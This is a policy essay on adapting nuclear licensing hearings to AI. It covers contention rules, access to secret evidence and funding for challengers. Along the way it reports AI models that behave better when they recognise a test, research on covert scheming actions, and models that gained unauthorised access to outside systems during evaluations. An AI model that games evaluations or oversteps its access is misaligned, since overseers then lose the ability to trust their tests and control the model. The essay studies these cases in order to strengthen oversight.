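### Two objections to GPT-6.2 Astra

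GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates what the six requirements would mean for a challenger. OpenAI published the model's system card, a report on its testing and safeguards, in November 2026. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

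Suppose OpenAI had needed a licence to release the model, under a law that copied the NRC's contention rule. Suppose also that, in its safety case, OpenAI had relied on the simulated tasks to show that the model would rarely overstep its instructions in real offices.

One challenger writes: "GPT-6.2 Astra is unsafe. AI models now know when they are in a test, so nobody can trust OpenAI's results."

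Another writes: "The safety case concludes that the model will rarely take improper actions at work, because it took fewer in simulated tasks. But the system card also reports more signs that the model recognises tests. OpenAI has not shown that the improvement remains when the model shows no such signs, so the simulated tasks do not support the conclusion."

The second challenger cites the relevant passages and attaches a statement from a researcher who designs such tests. The statement draws on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), in which Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested.

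| Requirement | Vague objection | Specific objection |
|---|---|---|
| Specific issue | Fails. "Unsafe" could refer to anything in the safety case. | Passes. The issue is whether the simulated tasks support the claim about real offices. |
| Basis | Barely passes. It gives a reason, but a very general one. | Passes. The model may behave better because it recognises the test. |
| Scope | Doubtful. It is mostly about AI models in general. | Passes. It concerns the release of this model. |
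| Materiality | Fails. It does not identify a finding that would change. | Passes if the licence depends on the claim about real offices. |
| Support | Fails. It cites nothing. | Passes. It cites the system card, an experiment and an expert's reasons. |
| Genuine dispute | Fails. OpenAI itself reported the signs of awareness. | Passes. It disputes what OpenAI concluded from the tests. |

The two challengers have the same worry, and the first may be right. But OpenAI could agree that the model often recognises tests and still defend its safety case, so the first objection gives a board nothing to decide. The second challenger identifies a missing comparison that OpenAI could make.

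Admitting the second objection would not mean it was correct. OpenAI might show that the model behaved just as well in the runs where it showed no sign of knowing it was being tested. The challenger could reply that a model may recognise a test without showing it, and the board would have to decide how much the comparison proved.

The second challenger could write a good contention only because OpenAI had published an awkward result. A developer that expected a hearing might publish less, and a strict contention rule would reward that. The regulator would therefore have to specify which results every safety case must contain. A challenger could then object to a missing result without knowing what it would have shown, just as an NRC petitioner can object when an application omits legally required information.

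### How to aim at a safety case

A safety case would be easier to challenge than a system card, because the developer has to explain what each piece of evidence is meant to prove. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, is at the top. Narrower claims support it, and test results and other evidence support those.

A challenger can attack any part of the case. In Buhl and colleagues' example of a model with no dangerous capabilities, a challenger who accepted the test results could still attack the argument by naming a dangerous capability that the developer failed to test for, or attack the scope by showing that users can connect the model to tools that the testers did not try.

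The tree also helps a board decide whether an objection is material. The developer's argument in this example depends on the model having no dangerous capabilities, so evidence that it has one would undermine the whole case. Another developer might rely on two safeguards and argue that either would be enough. To defeat that argument, a challenger would have to show that both fail, or that both depend on the same monitoring software and could fail together.

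In NRC practice, a contention based only on missing information becomes moot once the company supplies that information. A petitioner who thinks the new information is wrong has to file a new contention. An AI developer could similarly end a dispute within weeks by running a missing test. That would be a good result if the test were sound, but if it were not, the challenger would need a fair chance to object again, even after the original deadline.

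A challenger could also argue that the safety objective itself allows too much risk. In a reactor case, a board would usually refuse to hear such an objection if the NRC had set the limit in a regulation.

### Rules that a hearing cannot reopen

Under section 2.335 of the NRC's regulations, nobody may challenge an NRC rule in a licensing hearing. If a rule limits radiation, an intervenor can argue that the plant will exceed the limit but not that the limit is too high. The second argument belongs in a petition to change the rule for every plant.

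The bar saves boards from deciding the same general question repeatedly, perhaps with different answers. It also covers environmental findings that the NRC has written into its rules for all plants. Patel (2026) reports in *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* that in July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's use of this kind of general analysis.

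A party can ask for an exception if special circumstances mean that applying the rule would defeat its purpose. The Commission interprets this narrowly. In a 2005 decision on the Millstone plant in Connecticut, it required that the circumstances be unique to the plant and that the Commission had not considered them when it made the rule. The exception must also be necessary to deal with a significant safety problem.

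This arrangement depends on detailed rules. In the flood example, the town and the company can consult NRC regulations and guidance on how to estimate the worst flood, and much of the argument is about whether the company followed them. AI has few such rules, since SB 53 sets no maximum risk and the EU's code leaves developers to judge what risk is acceptable. No regulator has decided how often a model may misbehave in a simulated office, or how many signs of test awareness make a result unreliable.

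Choosing a number would solve the problem only if there were also an agreed way to measure the risk. Buhl and colleagues give an example target of a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year. If each test could represent a year of real use, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a catastrophe to be 95% confident of meeting that target. No test of a model represents a year of use by millions of people, so the developer has to rely on arguments about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. A board would have to judge those arguments even if everyone accepted the number.

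The comparison with reactors is weakest if the law does not specify what an AI regulator must find. Under the NRC's contention test, an objection must be capable of changing a required finding. Without required findings, nearly any objection could be material, or a board could dismiss nearly any objection as a matter of opinion.

### Hearings before there are standards

Nuclear regulators held hearings before they had most of their rules. The Atomic Energy Commission issued its first permits for commercial reactors in 1956 but did not adopt its general design criteria until 1971. Two disputes from those years suggest what could happen with AI.

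The first concerned Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor near Detroit. In 1956, the agency's own expert committee said it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The agency issued a construction permit anyway, expecting the company to answer the remaining questions before the plant ran. Labour unions contested the permit at a hearing and lost, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

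The Fermi accident does not prove the unions' case was right, since a better hearing might not have predicted a loose piece of metal. But it does show that an agency without standards can fall back on trusting that the answers will come later. An AI regulator would face the same temptation if a developer promised to finish its safety research after the model was in use. The reactor at least needed a second licence before it could run, so an AI law that allowed such promises would need a second decision too.

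The dispute over emergency cooling turned out better. In 1971, small-scale experiments raised doubts about whether emergency water would reach an overheating reactor core. The agency issued temporary criteria, and intervenors challenged them in one licensing case after another. The agency then moved the question into a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and included 125 days of testimony over about a year and a half. Researchers from the government's own laboratories expressed doubts about the agency's position.

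At the end of 1973, the agency adopted new criteria that, among other changes, lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Intervenors thought the new criteria were still too weak, and the issue of emergency cooling continued to delay some of the projects that Ehrlich studied. But the challenges had forced the agency to examine a doubtful standard in public and replace it with a stricter one that applied to every plant.

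An AI regulator could plan for this sequence. If three challengers objected to three different models because each model seemed to detect when it was being tested, the regulator could hold one proceeding on how developers should test such models instead of deciding the question case by case. It could open the proceeding to everyone with relevant expertise and write the answer into a rule.

#### What a board could decide in the meantime

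Until such rules existed, a board could still decide whether a developer's evidence supports the developer's claims. The second objection to GPT-6.2 Astra raises that question. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test may be a poor guide to how it behaves in real offices, and a board could see this without an official limit on improper actions. Experts could disagree about how serious the problem is, but they would be arguing about a particular result.

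A board could also hold a developer to its published safety framework. If the developer had promised extra protections for any model above a certain capability threshold, a challenger could argue that a new model had crossed it. The standard would already exist, and the developer could hardly call its own standard unreasonable. But a developer that expected such challenges would have a reason to make its promises vague or undemanding, so the regulator would first need to review the frameworks and set minimum requirements for them.

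The board would find it much harder to decide whether the risk itself is acceptable. Congress could give it a general standard, such as the ban on "unreasonable risk" that New York's legislature originally passed. Courts apply similar standards in other areas, often with the help of earlier decisions and industry practice. The first AI boards would have little of either, so two boards could reach opposite results on similar models.

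The burden of proof would then matter a great deal. If the developer had to prove safety and nobody agreed on how to do it, a strict board could refuse every challenged model, and a lenient one could accept whatever evidence was usual in the industry. Either way, the board would be making a policy choice that Congress or the regulator ought to make openly.

A hearing could work before detailed standards exist, but only if its scope were limited. The safest subjects for the first hearings are whether the evidence supports the developer's claims and whether the developer has kept its published commitments. The regulator should set the acceptable level of risk through a public rulemaking and use what it learns from contested cases to improve the rules on testing.

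An AI regulator should also make those rules easier to reopen than the NRC's. A test that works on this year's models may be useless on next year's, because the new models recognise it or can do things it does not cover. If the regulator copied the condition in the Millstone decision, a challenger would have to show that the problem was unique to one model. An outdated test would fail for many models at once, so the condition would block challenges when the test most needed replacing. The regulator could instead let a challenger with good evidence that a test no longer works ask for a temporary exception. It would then have a fixed period in which to revise the rule for everyone.

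## Access to secret evidence

Much of the evidence behind an AI safety determination never leaves the developer, so a challenger cannot count on an awkward result being public, as one was for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the evidence behind a nuclear licence is also secret, but the NRC has a procedure that lets opponents see part of it, sometimes before they have filed a contention.

### Four levels of secrecy

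Most of a company's application to the NRC is public. Anyone can read the main safety analysis, the environmental report and the agency's letters to the company, except for passages the NRC has agreed to withhold.

Proprietary information consists of trade secrets and other commercial material. To keep it out of the public file, a company must explain in a sworn statement why disclosure would do harm, and the NRC decides whether to withhold it. Security-related information could help someone attack a plant. Its most sensitive part, called Safeguards Information, covers details such as alarm layouts and guards' plans, and most people need a background check to read it. Classified information is the most restricted and includes facts that could help a country build nuclear weapons.

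In June 2009, GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment applied for a licence to enrich uranium with lasers at a plant near Wilmington, North Carolina. Enrichment makes reactor fuel, but a country can use the same technology to make material for a bomb, so parts of the application were classified. The NRC's *Application for License* (2010), the notice and order that opened the case, explains how an outsider could ask to see material at each level of secrecy.

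### Asking for documents before filing a contention

An outsider had ten days after the hearing notice appeared to request sensitive documents, and needed a good reason to ask later. Requesters had to explain how the plant could harm them and why the public version of a document did not contain enough information to write a specific contention.

To see Safeguards Information, the requester also had to name everyone who would read it, explain why each needed it for a particular contention, and show that the requester or a hired expert had the technical skill to use it. Each reader had to complete a background questionnaire, supply fingerprints and pay $200. The Commission warned that broad requests would probably fail.

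The NRC staff then had ten days to decide whether the requester was likely to have standing and had shown a real need. If the staff refused a request for proprietary or similar material, the requester had five days to challenge the refusal before a judge. The company had five days to object to a release that would harm its own interests, such as by exposing a trade secret.

| Step | Proprietary and similar material | Safeguards Information |
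|---|---|---|
| Request due | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Staff decide on standing and need | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Staff finish their checks and propose a protective order | Day 40 | Day 190 |
| Judge rules on the protective order | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Readers sign non-disclosure affidavits and get access | 3 days after the ruling | 3 days after the ruling |
| Contentions based on the documents due | 25 days after access | 25 days after access |
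| Company and staff answer | 25 days later | 25 days later |
| Requester replies | 7 days later | 7 days later |

If the judge approved the protective order on the day the staff proposed it, contentions would be due on day 68 for proprietary material and day 218 for Safeguards Information. The background check accounts for most of the difference. These are target dates, and real requests may take longer.

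People who received Safeguards Information had to store it securely, and NRC staff could inspect their storage arrangements before releasing it. Recipients could instead read the documents at a location the NRC had already approved.

Lawyers and witnesses for both an intervenor and the company needed a security clearance to see classified material, as did the NRC's own employees. The Commission did not set a timetable for clearances. It also barred arguments at the hearing about whether a document was properly classified, leaving that decision to government classification officials.

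The GE-Hitachi order let people read the relevant documents before filing their contentions. This is the procedure's most valuable feature, because a challenger who had to write a contention without those documents would often fail. Its weakness is that people had to say what they were looking for before they had seen it. A neighbour who suspects that the company has hidden something cannot do that, unlike a hydrologist who doubts one calculation.

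As of July 2026, the NRC's regulations in the eCFR still allowed the agency's Secretary to set up similar procedures in other cases. The hearing rule that took effect in December leaves less time for them. If the NRC kept the old access schedule in a case with a 30-day filing period, a petitioner would have to file all contentions that don't rely on the sensitive documents at least ten days before the staff finished preparing those documents. The petitioner could add contentions based on the documents later, but would have to write the rest of the case without them.

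### What the parties disclose later

Once a board admits a contention, the parties must disclose the relevant documents they hold. Under the NRC's ordinary rules, they also identify their experts and list any documents they are withholding as privileged or protected. An opponent can learn from the list that a document exists and then ask the board to order its release.

The GE-Hitachi plant fell under a more formal set of rules. The company and any intervenors would have had 45 days after the board's ruling to make their disclosures, and the Commission wanted at most one round of further requests. The staff had 30 days to produce their file. Nobody could demand more from the staff until they had published their safety or environmental review, unless the board decided that starting earlier would save time without disrupting the staff's work.

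Disclosure covers only the admitted contentions. A town arguing about floods cannot look through the company's welding files for problems. This limit protects the company from an expensive search, but it can also keep intervenors from finding an error that nobody suspects, like the one at Diablo Canyon.

### Whether security can defeat a hearing

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that has opposed Diablo Canyon since the 1970s, has litigated access to secret evidence twice, with very different results.

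The first dispute was about the plant's security plan. In 1977 an NRC appeal board ruled that intervenors could see the relevant parts of such a plan under a protective order if they had an expert competent to judge it. The appeal board later examined the Diablo Canyon plan in closed session, where the group was able to argue against it, and in 1981 found the plan adequate.

The second dispute began in 2002, after Pacific Gas and Electric applied to store used fuel at the site in dry casks. The group wanted the environmental review to consider a terrorist attack on the casks. The Commission refused, arguing among other things that nobody could meaningfully calculate the risk of an attack and that a public environmental review was the wrong place to discuss security.

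In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the NRC's reasons. It accepted that the NRC might have to keep some information from the public, but held that secrecy did not excuse the NRC from considering the question. The court added that people could contribute information to a review even if they could not read the result.

The NRC staff then studied the effects of an attack and concluded that they would not be significant. Mothers for Peace, which had already established that the agency must examine this risk, wanted to test that conclusion at a closed hearing, with access to the sensitive analysis under a protective order. The Commission refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal because no statute or regulation required the NRC to hold a closed hearing.

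Other courts did not go as far as the 2006 ruling. In 2009, the Third Circuit accepted that the NRC did not have to consider terrorism in its environmental review of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. The commissioners still disagreed about this when they issued the GE-Hitachi order. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, wrote that the NRC now knew how to analyse an attack and publish something meaningful about it while protecting classified information. He objected to providing this analysis only to people who lived in the Ninth Circuit's territory. Dale Klein and Kristine Svinicki replied that the agency's experience was very limited and did not show that such studies would produce useful information at every major facility.

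The two Diablo Canyon disputes suggest that a closed hearing on sensitive evidence is practical, since the NRC held one there. They also show that an agency may decline to hold one if the law gives it the choice. An AI regulator would often face the same choice, because evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks is likely to be sensitive. If Congress wanted outsiders to contest that evidence, it would have to explicitly create a right to a closed hearing.

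### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

No AI developer has a comparable duty to show its critics secret evidence. Some have given access to evaluators they chose, and METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of what an outsider can learn from such access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. In one section, the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The fifth of the section's eight numbered claims is that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated, and an appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models.

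Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

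The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

A challenger with only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and would have lacked the best evidence for an objection to the fifth claim. A board might still have found that objection immaterial, because the argument from limited capabilities could support the conclusion without the monitoring. The objection would matter much more for the next model, if that model could do serious harm.

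#### A sentence with a different meaning in private

A second pair of documents shows how much a summary can leave out. Anthropic's public report also covered the use of AI to speed up AI research, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

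In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The sentence Anthropic had made public was consistent with its central estimate, but nobody could have guessed from it how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. Without the private figures, a challenger who wanted to hold Anthropic to the threshold could not have made much of a case.

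METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know they are relying on METR's judgement and can't check it.

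### Access by invitation and access by right

Invited evaluators can see much more than an NRC intervenor with one admitted contention would. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the November assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The evaluators held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

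The terms of each engagement determine what the evaluators see. For one review, METR (2025) received an unredacted risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal criticism of it and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a March review of the company's Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The October review of misalignment relied on one document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

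The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's (2026) article for a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The company also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, but kept the right to redact confidential information, as the November assessment showed.

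*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's access to Anthropic cannot be a real check because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, though banks cannot ask those supervisors to leave.

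Gyges is right about authority. Bot Mutiny reports that during the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A party to an NRC case could have asked the board to order disclosure if the question was relevant to an admitted contention. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

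Invited reviews still have some value, though. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR published this conclusion even though it depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also opened up to some extent, joining Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents that developers use internally.

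An AI law could use both kinds of access. Embedded evaluators are better at finding problems, while outsiders with a legal right to the evidence are better placed to insist on an answer. If the regulator kept a list of everything the evaluators had read, a challenger could request particular items instead of guessing what the developer's files contained. If the developer objected to a request, a neutral judge would rule on it.

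### What a challenger would need to see

An AI developer has several kinds of secrets, and the harm from disclosing them depends on the kind. The table shows the main kinds of evidence and, for each, the least access that would probably let a challenger's expert test a claim.

| Evidence | Main harm if it spread | Narrowest useful access |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Dangerous answers could help someone make a weapon | Methods and scores for the expert; dangerous answers only for a cleared specialist |
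| Incident logs | Exposure of users' private data and unrepaired security flaws | Redacted records of the relevant incidents, and a description of how the developer searched for them |
| Training details | Loss of trade secrets to rival developers | The relevant steps only, for an expert who does not work for a rival |
| Use of the model | Discovery of ways around its safeguards | Supervised tests on the developer's computers |
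| Weights | Theft of the model and removal of its safeguards | No copy; the developer runs agreed experiments |

Test results are easier to share than their subject may suggest. An expert pursuing the objection to GPT-6.2 Astra would need only the rates of improper actions when the model showed signs of recognising a test and when it did not, and those numbers do not help anybody build a weapon. Even in a dispute about viruses, the expert could check how many requests the safeguards blocked without reading the answers that got through. Someone would have to read those answers only if the parties disagreed about whether they were dangerous.

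A developer may not know everything in its own incident logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, and found it in August only because it was collecting material to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

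Preparing evidence for an outsider exposed a gap in the first search, and reactor disclosure rules may help expose similar gaps. A challenger should learn how the developer searched, because an expert who received only the three known incidents would have had no reason to suspect a fourth. If the search were in doubt, an independent tester could run a new one on the developer's computers and report only the relevant results.

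Training details are the hardest case, because the facts that matter for safety can also be facts a rival would like to know. An estimate of how quickly a company's methods are improving helps show whether AI research is accelerating dangerously, but competitors could also learn from it what is possible. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is therefore plausible, although outsiders cannot tell whether it needed to redact so much. A judge who could read the redacted passages could decide. The NRC treats trade secrets this way, requiring the company to persuade someone else that they deserve protection.

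A challenger who believes that safeguards are easy to get around will usually have to try. The tests could run at the developer's offices, with staff recording each attempt, so that the developer could repair any weakness before others learned of it. To find out what a model is capable of, the expert might also need a version with the safeguards switched off, which calls for much closer supervision. (Such tests can be expensive, whoever performs them.)

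Almost nobody would need a copy of the weights. An expert could write an experiment that examines the model's internal workings and have the developer run it. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file, which changes if any of the weights change. A board could compare fingerprints to confirm that the developer had released the same model it had tested. This check would catch the nearest AI equivalent of the Diablo Canyon error without revealing anything about the model.

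### Inspection rooms, closed sessions and cleared lawyers

Courts already handle secret evidence in American patent cases about software, where a company often has to show its source code to an opponent. The federal court for northern California has a model order under which the opponent's experts read the code in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can print only limited extracts. They promise to use what they learn only for the case, and some cannot work on certain patent applications for two years afterwards. A similar restriction could keep a challenger's expert from taking an AI developer's training methods to a competitor.

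The *New York Times* and other publishers inspected OpenAI's training data under a comparable arrangement in their copyright lawsuit. OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the publishers' experts could search the data. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased some of the results by mistake, and the experts had to redo the work. An AI regulator that used inspection rooms should probably run the computers itself, or at least keep backups, so that a developer's mistake would not erase a challenger's work.

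In a closed session, the parties argue about the secret evidence in front of the judge. In American criminal cases that involve classified information, defence lawyers with security clearances can read documents that the public cannot. The judge may also let the government replace a document with a summary if the defendant can still make much the same case. The NRC's closed session on the Diablo Canyon security plan also allowed someone from each side to hear the evidence and answer it.

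The most restrictive method is to appoint a cleared lawyer for a party who may not see the evidence. British courts use these lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration and terrorism cases. Once special advocates have read the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent without permission. That person may know a fact that would disprove an allegation but never hear of the allegation. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the case against them to give effective instructions.

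The same problem would be less severe in an AI case. An advocacy group would seldom know a private fact about itself that could settle the dispute, and a cleared specialist could find many technical mistakes without the group's help. But the group's experts might know more about the disputed safeguard than the specialist, so the specialist should be able to tell them, in general terms, what kind of weakness to look for.

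A board could use these methods in order of severity. An inspection room and a protective order would be enough for most test results and training details. The board could close the hearing for evidence that might help an attacker or a weapon maker, and appoint a special advocate only if nobody on the challenger's side could obtain clearance. Clearance takes time, so a regulator would do better to clear a group of independent specialists before the first case than to wait until somebody files a contention.

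### Models that nobody has announced

None of these arrangements helps an outsider who does not know that a model exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which the company was using internally and did not plan to ship. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the other main model in its assessment of misalignment. No member of the public could have contested the company's safety determination about this very capable model when the company made it.

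The same report disclosed a safeguard failure, again long after outsiders could have objected. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, these filters were not running on conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A review can also miss the most important model. Neither Anthropic's February report nor METR's May review of it covered Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable than the models they assessed.

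Internal use can do harm outside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, not after a release. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of internal risks to the state, but the public has no right to see them in time to object. A developer's own framework may not help either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

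The NRC, by contrast, announced the proposed GE-Hitachi plant in the Federal Register even though parts of the application were classified. The notice disclosed who owned the company, where the plant would be, how much enrichment work it could do and how far it would enrich the uranium. It left out how the lasers worked, which readers did not need to know to decide whether to ask for a hearing.

An AI developer could publish a similarly short notice before it starts using a new model internally. The notice might give the planned start date, the dangerous capabilities the developer believes the model has, the safeguards it will rely on and the name of any outside reviewer. Rivals would learn that a stronger model existed, which would be a disadvantage for the developer, but Anthropic accepted much the same disadvantage when it disclosed Model 2.

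Deciding when the duty to give notice should begin is harder. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and a notice for each would be useless. A developer could also evade a vague rule by describing months of internal use as testing. The duty could begin when employees or AI agents first use a model for ordinary work, or when the model first gets access to systems outside a sealed test environment. Embedded evaluators and employees could report a missing notice to the regulator. If the government decided that even a model's existence had to stay secret, for example because the developer had built it for the military, the regulator could send the notice to an advocate with security clearance and the power to request a closed hearing.

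## Who pays for the challenger's experts

Challengers need experts to write an admissible contention and to make sense of any secret evidence they are allowed to see. In American reactor cases, intervenors pay for these experts themselves. State and local governments can use their own budgets, but most other intervenors rely on donations, foundation grants and volunteers.

### How Congress stopped the NRC from paying

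In the mid-1970s, the NRC considered funding intervenors. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, advised in 1976 that an agency could pay participants if it needed their help to make its decision. That November, the Commission declined to start a general funding programme and left the question to Congress.

In 1980 Congress banned the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses, through the law that funded the agency. The ban ended even a small program that gave intervenors free hearing transcripts. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that the ban also covered payments under the Equal Access to Justice Act, which lets some people recover their legal costs after they defeat the government.

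Congress made the ban permanent in 1992. Under section 502 of that year's Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, the NRC may not use money from that Act or later ones to "pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate, non-Federal parties intervening" in its proceedings. The ban covers states and tribes as well as campaign groups.

The ban on funding challengers would probably not cover an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, because Congress funds that department through a different spending law. The ban is also stricter than it needs to be to protect taxpayers, because companies with NRC licences already cover most of the agency's budget through fees. Those fees help pay for the staff and the judges but not for the challenger.

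### What a reactor case costs each side

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed its new hearing rule in March 2026, it estimated what each participant spends on a case under the old procedures. The figures are averages across all proceedings in which someone requests a hearing, including those in which the request fails.

| Participant | Hours per proceeding | Cost per hour | Cost per proceeding |
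|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3,925 | $459 | $1.80 million |
| Petitioner | 1,950 | $296 | $0.58 million |
| NRC staff | 4,150 | $158 | $0.66 million |
| Licensing boards and appeals staff | 4,700 | $158 | $0.74 million |

The agency had no data on what applicants or petitioners spend. It assumed that an applicant works nearly as many hours as the NRC staff, and that a petitioner works about half as many as the applicant. The petitioner's $296 rate blends rates ranging from an average of $734 for a lawyer to about $99 for a campaign group's own officers. Some of those officers are volunteers, so a group may need less cash than the table implies.

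A petitioner whose case reaches an evidentiary hearing will need more than the overall average of $0.58 million. The NRC expects two-thirds of proceedings to end before that stage. If those proceedings cost petitioners nothing, the average for the rest would be three times the overall figure, or about $1.7 million. The true average must therefore lie between $0.58 million and $1.7 million.

The applicant and the NRC staff usually both defend the application, and together they spend about four hours on a case for each hour the petitioner spends. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since the applicant must answer every contention while the petitioner chooses which ones to raise. But the gap also means a petitioner with one hydrologist may face several on the other side.

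In the final rule, according to Gayed, the NRC estimates combined spending at $59.9 million a year under the old procedures, up from $56.7 million in the proposal, and expects the new procedures to reduce it to $46.5 million. With 15 proceedings a year, average spending per proceeding would fall from about $4 million to $3.1 million. An applicant's hours would drop from 3,925 to 3,025.

Some of the changes will also save challengers money. For example, hearings will no longer be oral by default. But the staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, so an intervenor has to search the NRC's public database for the same documents. Hearings will also start sooner. Gayed quotes the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, as saying that one could begin "within a matter of weeks" after a board admits a contention. A large law firm can move people onto a case that quickly, but a small group's only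 expert may be busy.

#### Representation without a lawyer

When the NRC made its proposal, its rules let an officer or member represent a group at a hearing. The agency wanted to require a lawyer for everyone except individuals representing themselves. It estimated that this would raise a petitioner's average cost from $296 to $328 an hour. The whole proposal would have cut a petitioner's hours from 1,950 to 1,650, but the higher rate would have cancelled more than half of the saving, leaving the petitioner only about $36,000 better off per case.

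Gayed reports that the final rule kept non-lawyers' ability to represent themselves. The proposal would not have taken that right from individuals, so the NRC probably also dropped the lawyer requirement for groups, though Gayed's wording is ambiguous.

An AI regulator should let groups appear without a lawyer. Many of the people best able to criticise a safety case are researchers in small organisations, and a board can read a technical argument without a lawyer's help. Groups without a lawyer would still be at a disadvantage on procedure, as Epstein was at Susquehanna.

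### Paying afterwards in California

The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets the prices that private utilities charge for electricity and gas, has run an intervenor compensation programme since the 1980s. A group that wants to be paid files a notice early in the case with its plans and a cost estimate. It must also show financial hardship, which it can do by showing that each member has little money at stake compared with the cost of taking part. That would be true of almost any group worried about a catastrophic AI risk.

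After the decision, the group has 60 days to submit a claim with records of its hours. The group must have made a "substantial contribution", which means that the commission adopted at least some of its factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. The utility then pays the group and recovers the money from its customers.

The commission also limits hourly rates. In 2008 it allowed between $155 and $390 an hour for an expert with at least 13 years' experience, and it has raised the rates since. Awards across all cases have typically totaled several million dollars a year, compared with the billions in utility spending that the commission reviews.

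A group that can lose everything it spends has a strong reason to drop weak arguments. But it has to pay its experts while it waits, which favours established organisations with savings. It may also avoid a serious objection that it has only a modest chance of proving, even though a safety hearing ought to examine small chances of disaster.

### Paying in advance in Canada

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, commits money to participants before a hearing. Under a programme it set up in 2011, people and groups apply by explaining what they would contribute and what it would cost. A committee from outside the commission's staff reviews the applications and recommends how much each applicant should get. Recipients sign an agreement, submit their evidence and recover approved expenses such as experts' fees and travel.

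Funding for one hearing has usually ranged from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars, divided among several recipients. This pays for a smaller role than an NRC intervenor has. Most participants submit a written report and speak to the commissioners for about ten minutes, without cross-examining anyone. A similar sum would not cover a full contested hearing.

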